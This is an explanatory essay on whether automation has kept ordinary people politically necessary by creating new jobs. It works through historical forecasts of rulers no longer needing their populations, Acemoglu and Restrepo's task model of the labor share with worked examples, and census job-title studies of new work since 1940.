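# Has automation kept ordinary people politically necessary by creating new human roles?

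## The claim and the forecasts it is meant to explain

Political dispensability is the condition in which rulers can get revenue, output, security and obedience without the cooperation of most of the population. No industrial country has reached it, but writers have predicted it for about a century. A dispensability forecast is a prediction that some technology will bring it about. Between the world wars, writers expected the tank to do so; in 1945, the atomic bomb; in the 1960s, the computer-controlled factory; and in the 1980s, the industrial robot. None of the well-known forecasts came true as its author described, although parts of each did.

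A common explanation for the failed forecasts is that the machines themselves required people. People had to build, drive, fuel, repair and command the tank, and none of those jobs existed before it did. A new human dependency is a need for people created by adopting a machine. On this account, automation kept creating new jobs for ordinary people as it eliminated old ones, so their rulers went on needing them.

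The explanation matters in practice because of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can take on many kinds of task, including tasks nobody built it for. If new roles kept people necessary, a machine that can also fill those roles removes that protection. If something else kept them necessary, AI might not affect it, or might weaken it in some other way.

### Why being needed can bring power

A ruler who wants something that only the population can supply has to take some account of what the population wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this old idea at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish two ways in which people keep governments and economies roughly in line with their interests. People do this explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy or go on strike. They also do it implicitly, because governments and economies can't run without human labor and judgment.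 Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

They hold that states depend on citizens for labor, taxes and military service. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this dependence pushed states toward more inclusive institutions. A government that wants a productive economy needs educated workers, so it pays for schools. A government that wants a motivated army drawn from the general population has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection works in a similar way, since it relies mostly on people paying without being forced.

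In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the historian Harold James argues that both world wars widened the franchise because governments had to reward soldiers and their families for their sacrifices. James adds that the medieval aristocracy claimed power because it did the fighting, and that this claim lost its force when aristocrats left the battlefield for life at court. James expects drone warfare to weaken everyone else's claim to power in a similar way.

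Dictators face a weaker version of the same constraint. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. A dictator may therefore need active support from only a fairly small number of people, but still needs some.

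The nearest thing to a test of the theory is the rentier state, which lives on oil money or similar income from outside. Rentier governments tax their citizens little, and the citizens in turn take less part in politics, while the governments use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the military. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and invested in one, and within about two generations both countries had become democracies. These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because oil states differ from their neighbors in many ways besides their tax systems.

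One objection is that people are often needed without having power. Cotton planters in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers, who had no vote and no right to leave. These workers lacked leverage, the power to win concessions by withholding work, because planters could use law and violence to force them to work.

The military argument has the same gap. A forum post called *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives a familiar version, in which gunpowder shifted the advantage from armored knights to masses of ordinary men, democracy followed, and cheap smart weapons may now reverse the process. One commenter asked why there was no democracy in 1500, when longbows, pikes and guns had already beaten the knight. Another thought the post had the causes backwards. In this commenter's view, interchangeable peasants with weapons never got much, and the groups that won political rights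 were trained fighters, numerous enough that a ruler had to consult them and prosperous enough to organize, like the heavy infantry of Athens. If that is right, headcount matters less than how hard people are to replace and how well they can act together.

The longest argument under the post was about military occupation. One commenter said that no practical number of robots could hold a mine against a hostile population, so rulers would always need some consent. The reply was that a ruler who wanted only the ore, and had machines to dig and guard it, could do without consent. Both sides more or less agreed that a ruler prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants would not need their consent. So a state with robot soldiers might still need its people's acquiescence, but only if it has scruples or fears the consequences of mass killing.

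### Tanks, bombs, computers and horses

Between the world wars, the soldiers who argued for small tank armies did so for military reasons. J. F. C. Fuller, a senior staff officer of Britain's Tank Corps in the First World War, later argued that small mechanized forces would make the huge conscript army obsolete. In France, Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, proposed a professional armored force of about 100,000 men in a 1934 book. The reasoning was that machines multiply what each soldier can do but take years to master, so a modern army should be small, skilled and permanent. The political conclusions came mostly from de Gaulle's opponents. French republicans had long seen the citizen army as a safeguard of the Republic, and socialists such as Léon Blum feared what a government, or a general, might do with a professional one.

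The forecast was right about tactics, but mass armies still fought the Second World War. In May 1940 Germany broke the French army with ten armored divisions, but more than a hundred ordinary divisions came with them, and the armies that fought the rest of the war had millions of conscripts. Small professional armies came later. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France phased out conscription around 2000, and both remained democracies.

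In *You and the Atom Bomb* (*Tribune*, 19 October 1945), George Orwell called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical weapons". He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives the common people a chance. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make muskets. Rifles were more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could put up a fight. After that, he wrote, every advance favored the state, and by 1945 only three countries could wage war on the grand scale.

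Only three or four countries could afford the atomic bomb, and Orwell expected them to agree tacitly never to use it on one another. They would rule the world between them, and the bomb might end up "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". He thought the result could be an epoch as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

Orwell's mechanism differs from the one behind the tank armies. In his account, rulers still need as many people, but those people can't win a fight against them. His essay stresses that the bomb takes an enormous industrial effort to make, and the American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Orwell drew no comfort from all that labor because he thought what mattered was who ended up with the weapon.

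Much of Orwell's diplomatic forecast was right. Several states built the bomb, none has used it in war since 1945, and his phrase for the permanent hostility between them, "cold war", became the name of the period. His political forecast failed. Most colonized peoples won independence over the next thirty years, often by fighting with rifles. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) noted that Orwell also did not foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

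The warnings of the 1960s started with the factory and the office. On 22 March 1964, the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student activist Tom Hayden, the Detroit auto worker James Boggs and others sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers, who called themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), were most worried about "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines.

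They argued that an industrial economy distributes the right to consume mainly through jobs. They thought cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with little human cooperation, so machines would absorb a growing share of resources while displaced workers lived on unemployment insurance and welfare. Those workers would buy less, which would put other people out of work.

They cited figures to support this. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. A durable machine might already cost a third of the annual wage of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had been at least 5.5 percent so far that decade, and they believed that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. They attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts.

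The signers' political predictions were less definite. If the change were left to the market, it would bring misery "and perhaps political chaos", along with a permanent class of jobless people whom they described as voiceless. With a guaranteed income for everyone, it could bring "a true democracy of participation". They foresaw most people losing the economic basis of their political voice and wanted the state to supply another, but neither outcome they described is quite a government that can do without its people.

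The committee wanted a transition program that would create plenty of new work, including training an extra 100,000 teachers a year and public works that would create at least 150,000 jobs for every billion dollars spent. Two of the signers, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, objected in a footnote that machines, not people, would fill new openings in conventional work. A few months later, Theobald's *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) went further, claiming that a few people at computers could often control a whole system of machines and that manufacturers were building the latest machines "practically to repair themselves". If that had been true in 1964, automation would have stopped creating new ways of depending on people then.

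The predicted job losses did not come, or not on any scale that mattered. American unemployment fell below 4 percent in 1966 and stayed there until the end of the decade. The wartime economy had a good deal to do with that, so the episode is weaker evidence against the memorandum than it looks. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, a recent commentary on the politics of AI, uses the memorandum as a cautionary tale about experts, since the job losses they thought urgent never came, but suggests that AI may turn out differently.

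The forecast came closest to the truth for Black industrial workers. Boggs (1966), in *The Negro and Cybernation*, argued that employers had always left Black Americans the work that white Americans would not do, in foundries, mines and furnace rooms, and that cybernation was now eliminating those jobs in particular. The sociologist Sidney Willhelm (1970), in *Who needs the Negro?*, argued that a minority whose labor the majority had exploited would be in greater danger once the majority had no use for that labor. Rubenstein (1984), in *Technology, Unemployment and Genocide*, reports that Willhelm thought an attempt to exterminate unemployed Black Americans was possible someday, and that critics called this extreme paranoia. Rubenstein, a scholar of religion who saw mass unemployment and genocide as related products of modernization, thought the critics had overlooked that Willhelm feared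 this in a time of acute scarcity, not in the prosperous present. Willhelm returned to the subject in *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* (1986), subtitled "A Prelude to Genocide?".

That did not happen. Black workers did lose industrial jobs in large numbers, for reasons that included plant closures, recession and discrimination as well as automation, and in Detroit in 1980 their unemployment rate was double the city's average. But their formal political power grew over the same years. The number of Black elected officials in the United States rose from roughly 1,500 in 1970 to roughly 9,000 in 2000. This counts against the view that a group's political standing simply follows the economy's need for its labor.

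In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which had been indispensable to farming and transport until tractors and trucks replaced them. Cheaper feed could have delayed this a little but not prevented it, and Leontief thought the same was true of wage cuts for workers facing computers and robots. The political worry was that once most people no longer got their income from wages, governments would have to find another way to distribute it.

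The comparison is accurate about horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. The tractor created new work for drivers, mechanics and refinery hands, but horses could do none of it. People could do that work, and so far this has kept them employed. Total employment in the United States has risen by more than half since 1983. Some of Leontief's forecast came true. Factory employment fell from about 17 million to under 13 million, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes an hourglass-shaped job market, in which technology has led to more work in fields like finance and food service and less in between. Kulveit and colleagues put the share of American income that goes to workers at around 60 percent for over a century, but on other measures it has slipped since about 2000.

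### Three claims in one explanation

The idea that new roles kept people necessary contains three claims, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all three.

A. Machines created new roles for people.

B. The people who held those roles had leverage.

C. This was the main reason the forecasts failed.

Claim A is the easiest to believe. Kulveit and colleagues more or less take it for granted for the past, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. They say earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or doing sums, and people moved on to more complex ones, but they do not measure this pattern. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant. They worry that AI can increasingly do that part too.

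How much claim A explains depends on how many jobs automation creates compared with how many it removes. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the magazine *Dissent* from the mid-1950s, reported that in highly automated plants up to then, total labor had fallen radically while maintenance workers had become a much larger share of those who remained. A hypothetical plant with 1,000 workers, 50 of them in maintenance, might automate and keep 200, 80 of them in maintenance. Automation would have created 30 maintenance jobs and raised maintenance from 5% to 40% of the workforce, but the plant would need 800 fewer workers. The maintenance figures alone would seem to support claim A, but for the forecasts to fail, enough other new work has to appear somewhere for the 800.

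Claim B can fail even where the new roles are real and numerous, as with tank mechanics. Tanks soon stop running without mechanics, so an army that buys tanks needs mechanics it didn't need before, and Claim A holds. Now suppose the mechanics of one regiment refuse to work until the government extends the vote to more people. They are soldiers, so the refusal is mutiny and their officers can lock them up. Mechanics from another regiment can fill in while the army school trains replacements, which might take some months. The army still needs mechanics, but as long as it can replace these ones, they have nothing to bargain with and Claim B fails.

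The strength of the mechanics' position depends on details that have little to do with engines. The same job would put them in a strong position if they were civilians who could legally quit, their skill took five years to learn, they all belonged to one union, and a war began.

Claim C is the hardest to establish, because A and B could both be true and the forecasts could still have failed for some other reason. The machines may have done less than their promoters promised, or people who could already vote may have used their votes to protect themselves. Emigration also relieved some of the pressure. By Rubenstein's figures, about 280,000 people a year left Europe in the late 1870s and two million in 1910, and he thought this had hidden how many people industry had made superfluous. Claim C also need not hold equally for every forecast. It is most likely to hold for *The Triple Revolution*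 and for Leontief, who predicted that work would run out when it did not. It looks weaker for Orwell, because although the bomb created tens of thousands of new roles, it would be odd to credit the people who held them with the independence of India or the fall of the Soviet Union.

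## The economic theory of new tasks

Economics has a precise version of Claim A, that machines created new roles for people. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, developed it in *The Race between man and machine* (2018) and gave a simpler version in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Their framework has become a standard tool for studying automation, and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, relies on it.

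Earlier models had no good way to describe a machine replacing a worker. They assumed that new technology made labor or capital more productive in every task, so a robot counted as better capital. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out in *Tasks at work* (2025), a handbook chapter on the newer framework, that better capital in such a model always raises the wages of every group of workers. The assumptions of these models therefore ruled out any harm to workers from automation.

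### Tasks on a line

In this framework, a task is a unit of productive activity, which a person or a machine can do. Making and selling a smartphone takes design, chip manufacturing, assembly, quality control, advertising and many other tasks, and firms give each task to the person or machine that does it most cheaply.

Acemoglu and Restrepo put tasks on a line, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines, with the tasks that suit people on the right. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so it is always one unit long. A point I on the line is the limit of what machines can do. The simple version of the model assumes that machines are cheap enough for firms to use them up to that limit, so machines do the tasks from N − 1 to I and people do the rest.

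Automation moves I to the right, which leaves fewer tasks for people. The resulting fall in demand for labor is the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, so the economy produces more and needs more of the tasks that people still do. This rise in demand for labor is the productivity effect, which can be larger or smaller than the displacement effect.

New tasks move N, the right end of the line, further right. When people can do these tasks better or more cheaply than machines, demand for labor rises, which is called the reinstatement effect. Because the line's length is fixed, each new task also replaces an old one at the left end that machines were doing.

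The model's main output is the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers:

labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × p^(1 − σ)]

Γ is the portion of tasks that people do, weighted by how productive people and machines are at their tasks. The price ratio p is the cost of capital divided by the wage, each adjusted for productivity, so p is low when machines are cheap relative to workers. σ measures how easily the economy substitutes one task for another when their prices change.

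When σ is 1, the exponent is zero, so the price ratio drops out and the labor share equals Γ, which in this case is just N − I, the length of the stretch of line that people work on. This is because every task then gets the same share of total spending, whatever it costs.

### A worked example

Suppose N is 1, I is 0.4 and σ is 1. The line runs from 0 to 1. Machines do the first 0.4 and people do the other 0.6, so workers get 60 percent of income.

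Now automation moves I to 0.5, and the labor share falls to 0.5. Whether workers lose money depends on the productivity effect. If output rises to 110, they get 55, 5 less than before. Output has to reach 120 for them to break even. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the machines are just good enough to replace people but save little money. This kind of automation is the most likely to leave workers worse off.

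Average pay can rise even when the labor share falls. In the 2025 chapter's model, markets are competitive and firms can buy any number of machines at a constant cost. Under those conditions, output always grows by enough to raise the average wage, although particular groups of workers can still be worse off.

Next, new tasks appear and N rises to 1.1. The line now runs from 0.1 to 1.1, with machines doing the tasks from 0.1 to 0.5 and people doing those from 0.5 to 1.1. The labor share is back at 0.6. Even if output stays at 110, workers get 66, more than they had at the start. If this cycle keeps repeating, machines can keep taking over tasks from people while wages grow.

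The recovery is this quick partly because each new task replaces an old one that machines were doing. In the 2025 chapter, new tasks add to the old ones instead. With the same numbers, 0.1 of new tasks would give people 0.6 out of 1.1, a share of about 0.55. Getting the share back to 0.6 would take 0.25 of new tasks, two and a half times as many.

The example also leaves out the effect of cheaper machines when σ is below 1. Suppose σ is 0.5, Γ is 0.5, and the price ratio p falls from 1 to 0.25 because machines get better at tasks they already do. The formula gives a labor share that rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, even though no new tasks have appeared. The economy can't easily replace what people produce with what machines produce, so it spends a larger part of its income on people's work. People could therefore have stayed necessary because their old work became more valuable, rather than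 because they gained new roles.

### Who does the new tasks

New tasks don't raise the labor share if machines do them. In the example, automation has cut the share to 0.5 before N rises to 1.1. If machines do all the tasks between 1 and 1.1, people still do those from 0.5 to 1, so the share stays at 0.5. The new machine tasks have only replaced old machine tasks. Each further round of automation lowers the labor share by another 0.1, with no new human tasks to offset the loss.

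| Stage | Line of tasks | Machines do | People do | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| After automation | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| New tasks go to people | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |
| New tasks go to machines | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 and 1 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Six such rounds from the start | 0.6 to 1.6 | everything | nothing | 0 |

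After six rounds, people have no tasks left, although the economy has created as many new tasks as in the happier version. In the last two rows the labor share no longer equals N − I, because that rule holds only when people do every task to the right of I.

The optimistic result depends on the assumption that people have the advantage in new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo define the new tasks in their model as ones "in which labor has a comparative advantage", so new tasks always raise the labor share. They note in the first footnote of the 2019 paper that some new tasks favor machines. In their 2025 chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a new widget design, which creates a new task for the computer-controlled machine tool that will make the widget. They leave such tasks out to save space, and because these tasks have mattered less for the changes in American wages that they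 want to explain.

That is a reasonable choice for a study of 1980 to 2016 but a bad basis for a forecast, and a second assumption in the same chapter is a worse one. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do. They need a condition of this kind to ensure that the model has a single solution with finite output, and they say they could weaken it, but the model would be more complicated. They also say the assumption implies that technology will never make any group completely redundant. Because the model assumes this, it can't be evidence that people will always be needed.

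The same is true of the jobs that machines create. Acemoglu and colleagues note that robots can do many tasks with little human help, while programming, maintaining and servicing them are separate tasks "that remain labor-intensive". This is the new human dependency described in the first section, and the model assumes it. The model also counts much new work that no machine depends on. The chapter's examples include radiologists, whose profession exists because of X-ray equipment, but also sommeliers, who owe their jobs to richer customers with a taste for wine.

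There is a decent argument for assuming that people have the advantage in new tasks. When work is new, usually nobody has worked out the steps, customers keep changing their minds, and an engineer can't design a machine for the job until someone knows what it consists of. People therefore do the work first, and machines take over once it becomes routine. But this argument depends on machines continuing to need someone to specify the job for them, as they have up to now.

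The economist Daniel Susskind challenged that premise on different grounds in *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017). Earlier task models relied on a distinction between routine tasks, whose steps people can explain, and non-routine ones, whose steps they can't. Susskind argued that machines don't have to follow the rules people follow, so people's inability to explain what they do no longer protects their jobs. He cited predictions that soon proved wrong. In 2003, economists named driving as hard to automate, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015, an economist said the same of recognizing a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app did it before the end of the year.

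Susskind's own model has two kinds of capital, and every good takes two tasks. Traditional capital does one task, and either a person or "advanced" capital does the other. If 60 percent of spending on each good goes to the second task, people earn 60 percent of income when they do that task for every good, 30 percent when advanced capital does it for half the goods, and nothing when advanced capital does it for all of them. When traditional capital improves, wages keep pace with the returns to capital, as the optimists expect. Improving advanced capital leaves people with fewer and fewer tasks, and wages fall toward zero as its owners accumulate more of it.

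Machines may well make the remaining work more valuable, as the usual reassurance holds, but this model shows that people benefit only if they are the ones doing that work. It doesn't show that reinstatement must fail, because its range of goods is fixed and it therefore has no new tasks.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the long-run labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks for people appear and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance automation, with all other assumptions unchanged. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) counts overseeing AI systems, writing their prompts and checking their output among the new human tasks. In that model, more capable AI creates more such tasks, but with diminishing returns, and the labor share holds up only while new tasks absorb workers faster than AI displaces them. The model assumes that people will keep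 the job of checking AI, which is an empirical question.

### Why new tasks may not come

In the 2019 model, I and N are separate numbers, and a rise in one doesn't cause a rise in the other. The model predicts what will happen if new tasks come, but it gives no reason to expect them.

The reason, according to the 2018 paper, is that automation makes labor cheaper. In its model, innovators can develop either machines that replace people in existing tasks or new tasks for people to do, and they choose whichever pays better. Suppose an hour of labor costs $20 and a machine can do the same work for $18. Building the machine is profitable, but a new service that takes an hour of a person's time and would sell for $17 is not, so nobody offers it. If automation spreads and the cost of labor drops to $16, the new service becomes profitable and the next $18 machine does not. Automation has then reduced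 the incentive to automate further and created an opening for new work.

The cost of labor here is the wage relative to what workers produce, so it can fall while wages rise if productivity rises faster.

Acemoglu and Restrepo called this a powerful force toward balanced growth, but said in the same passage that there was "no guarantee" it was powerful enough. In their model, if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy eventually automates every task. Otherwise, automation and new tasks advance together and the labor share stabilizes. Their theory therefore allows for an economy that produces everything without workers, although it is the theory people most often cite against that possibility.

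Cheap labor also doesn't create jobs for people if machines can do the new tasks for less. If a machine could provide the new service for $10, no one would hire a person to do it for $16. Wages would have to fall below $10, and fall again each time the machine got cheaper. Leontief made the same point about horses and cheaper feed.

Even when the mechanism works, workers lose ground first. Employers create the new jobs because people have become cheap to hire, which leaves those people poorly placed to make political demands.

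### What the theory leaves out

The model is about wages and the demand for labor, so it bears on claim A and hardly at all on claim B, that people in the new roles had leverage. In the basic versions, markets are competitive. Firms hire at the going wage until everyone who wants work has it, and nobody strikes, joins a union or refuses an order. If one worker left, output would fall slightly and the firm would hire another at the same wage. The model would represent the tank mechanics of the first section as a demand for mechanics, whether they were free to quit or under military law.

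The labor share also doesn't measure how income is divided among workers. Political dispensability concerns most of the population, and a labor share of 60 percent is compatible with most people earning very little. If 100 workers share an income of 60, they might get 0.6 each, or 10 of them might get 5 each and the other 90 about 0.11 each. The labor share is the same in both cases, but in the second the economy could lose most of its workers with little loss of output.

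New tasks can also go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Suppose that in the worked example factory workers and office workers each do 0.3 of the tasks. Automation takes 0.1 from the factory workers, and the new 0.1 goes to the office workers. The total is still 0.6, but factory workers' share of income has fallen by a third and office workers' share has risen by a third. A stable total like this would have been little help to the Black industrial workers whom Boggs wrote about.

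Rulers also need things besides output. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has an interest in the labor share. But soldiers and police earn only a small part of national income, so if machines replaced them all, the labor share would hardly change, even though the government might no longer need anyone's cooperation to stay in power.

Acemoglu treats workers' power as separate from the creation of new tasks. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), he and Johnson, another MIT economist, studied the British cotton industry of the early Industrial Revolution. Cotton became one of the largest sectors of the economy, yet the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades, and the new factory jobs came with close surveillance and little autonomy. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks or enough extra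 hiring in related industries, and that even then wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for their share. The MIT Stone Center's short summary of their argument, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), also lists "sufficient power" as a separate condition.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new roles may do workers little good unless workers already have some power. This nearly reverses the idea that new roles give people power.

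## Measurements of new work since 1940

Some economists have inferred the amount of new work in the United States from how industries divide their income between labor and capital, and others have counted new job titles in the census. The income figures suggest that new work made up for automation until the 1980s and has only partly done so since. The census titles give a better idea of what the new work was and who got it.

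### Inferring new tasks from labor shares

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to American industries from 1947 to 2017. In the model, an industry's labor share can change because workers become cheaper or more expensive relative to machines, or because tasks shift between people and machines. They estimated how much of each change came from prices and attributed the rest to shifts in tasks. They counted this remainder as displacement if it was negative over a five-year period and as reinstatement if it was positive.

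Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60 to 58 percent over five years, although price changes alone would have raised it to 61 percent. The 3-point difference counts as displacement.

From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so they almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent. Over thirty years, that gap leaves labor demand about 10 percent lower than it would have been if the two had balanced. About two thirds of the change between the periods came from faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and one third from weaker reinstatement.

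These figures are not based on observed tasks, and within any one industry the method measures only the net change. If automation in the example had actually taken 5 points from workers and new tasks had returned 2, the result would still be 3 points of displacement and no reinstatement. The displacement and reinstatement figures are therefore both probably too low, even if the difference between them is right.

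A bigger problem is that labor shares can change even when no task moves between workers and machines. If a company gains enough market power to raise its prices, or sends the labor-intensive part of its production abroad, its labor share falls and the method counts this as displacement. If a union wins a large raise, the method may count part of it as reinstatement. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s and about a tenth in 2017, so workers' bargaining power may explain some of the apparent creation of new tasks in the earlier period, and its decline may explain some of the apparent automation in the later one. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared their results with other signs of automation and new work, such as the spread of robots and the appearance of occupations new to an industry, and these mostly agreed. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be only an artifact,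 but 0.35 is still an imprecise estimate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's older example is American farming. Horse-drawn reapers and other machines took over much of the field work in the second half of the nineteenth century, and labor's share of farm income fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in 1910. In industry, labor's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. Industry was also growing much faster, so workers were moving from farming into industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the rise in labor's share there as a sign that industry was creating new tasks for people.

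Some of those industrial workers built reapers, but far more made cloth, steel, shoes and other things that had little to do with mechanized farming. The reaper therefore did not create most of the jobs that replaced the farm work it eliminated. The postwar figures may obscure a similar pattern. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a short summary of the paper, attributes most of the tasks that offset displacement to "other, coincident developments." The summary does include one technology, internet search, which probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians but also created work for web page designers and people who help websites rank higher in search results.

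### Counting job titles

The US census asks people to describe their occupation in their own words. Coders look up each answer in an index that sorts about 35,000 job titles into a few hundred broader occupations. When coders keep finding a title that isn't in the index, managers at the Census Bureau review it and may add it. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in 1900 and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950.

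In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Lin worked out how to measure new work with this index by comparing each edition with the next to find new titles. The published data don't show how many people hold each title, so Lin assumed that the workers in an occupation are spread evenly over its titles. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the method counts 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

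In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended this to 1940 through 2018. They checked each edition by computer and by hand and removed titles that the Bureau had only reworded. "Software applications developer", for instance, did not count as new because "software developer" was already listed. They estimated that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

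Some of the titles describe the kind of role that the explanation for the failed forecasts relies on. "Automatic welding machine operator" entered the index in 1940, "Controller, remotely piloted vehicle" in 1980 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. But the index also added tattooers in 1950, hypnotherapists in 1980 and drama therapists in 2018, and no machine depends on them. Many other new titles describe specialties within older work. Solar electricians are electricians, for example, and people cared for fingernails long before the job got a title in 2000. A new title shows that a job had become distinct and common enough to list, but not that the economy had come to need people in a new way.

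### Why one study finds 60 percent and another 18

Two years later, the same economists had access to individual workers' written answers. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential Census Bureau survey data on about 18 million workers for 2011 and 2014 to 2023, together with the full census records of 1940 and 1950. A program compared each worker's answer with the titles in the index for the same occupation and picked the closest. If the closest title was new but the match was poor, the economists counted the job as old.

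They found that 18.3 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970. Much of the gap between this figure and 60 percent comes from the starting date, because a job title from 1955 counts as new in the 2024 study but old in this one. The rest comes from the method, since Autor and colleagues got 32.8 percent when they applied Lin's assumption to the period since 1970.

| Titles new since | Workers in | Method | Share in new work |
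|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2018 | Estimated from the number of titles | About 60% |
| 1970 | 2011–2023 | Estimated from the number of titles | 33% |
| 1970 | 2011–2023 | Counted from workers' own answers | 18% |
| 1930 | 1950 | Counted from workers' own answers | 7% |

Lin's assumption gives too high a figure because new titles usually start with few people in them. In sales, 45 percent of the titles were new since 1970, but only 7 percent of the workers held one. In health services, by contrast, 43 percent of the titles were new and 54 percent of the workers held one. The direct count may be somewhat low because of the strict rule for poor matches and because the latest edition of the index dates from 2018, so it misses almost all the jobs that generative AI has created.

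There is no direct count for the whole period since 1940. If the old method overstated its figure for that period by as much as it overstated the one since 1970, the true share would be about a third. It is probably higher, because the method probably overstates older titles less, since they have had longer to gain workers. More than four fifths of American workers in 2011–2023 were in kinds of job that already existed in 1970, and fifty years of computers and robots had not made those jobs unnecessary. New roles can't directly explain why these people still had work, although people who moved into new roles left fewer competing for the old ones.

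### Which inventions bring new job titles

The 2024 study also has the best evidence on whether automation itself creates the new jobs. Autor and colleagues used a computer to compare the text of American patents since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. They called a patent an automation patent if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and an augmentation patent if it resembled what the occupation provides, as described in census titles. An augmentation patent is one likely to make the occupation's product better or more varied. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing is an automation patent for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent on strengthening and repairing fingernails is an augmentation patent for manicurists.

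An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Occupations with many automation patents also gained more titles, but they tended to have many augmentation patents too. Once the economists held augmentation patents constant, automation patents made almost no difference. To better isolate cause and effect, they looked only at patents that followed from unexpected breakthroughs twenty years earlier, and again only augmentation patents led to new titles. A 10 percent increase in augmentation patents raised employment in an occupation by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while the same increase in automation patents lowered it by about 0.42 percent.

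On average, occupations that machines automated did not gain new kinds of work as a result. This goes against the simplest version of claim A, in which a machine that takes over a job creates a new job of looking after the machine. But the test compares occupations with one another, so it can miss a machine that replaces people in one occupation and creates work in another. This does seem to happen. Patents from 2010 to 2018 that augmented the work of computer scientists and systems analysts most often also automated the work of technicians and clerks. One of them, for storing confidential information, helps systems analysts and replaces billing clerks. In such cases, automation creates a new dependency on people other than those it replaced.

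Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation also creates new tasks for machines, but they could not measure those tasks because the census lists only jobs that people hold. Their index therefore can't show what fraction of all new tasks went to people.

Besides inventions, population changes such as aging led to new titles for waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses by raising demand for their services. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it hit. Governments can also create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. The 2026 study found that by 1950 the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in others, though there had been no such difference in 1940. People who had lived there before the war got many of the new jobs.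 The effect is modest next to a national share of 7 percent, but it bears more directly on the political argument than the patent data do, because the government badly needed production.

The link between augmentation patents and new titles also weakened. Before 1980, 10 percent more augmentation patents went with about 2.6 percent more new titles, compared with about 1.4 percent more after 1980. Automation patents seem to have reduced employment more after 1980 than before, while the employment gains from augmentation patents did not grow. Autor and colleagues warn that their patent measures are too rough to settle the size of this change. But the change fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding, from a different kind of data, that displacement sped up while reinstatement weakened.

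### Who gets the new jobs and what they pay

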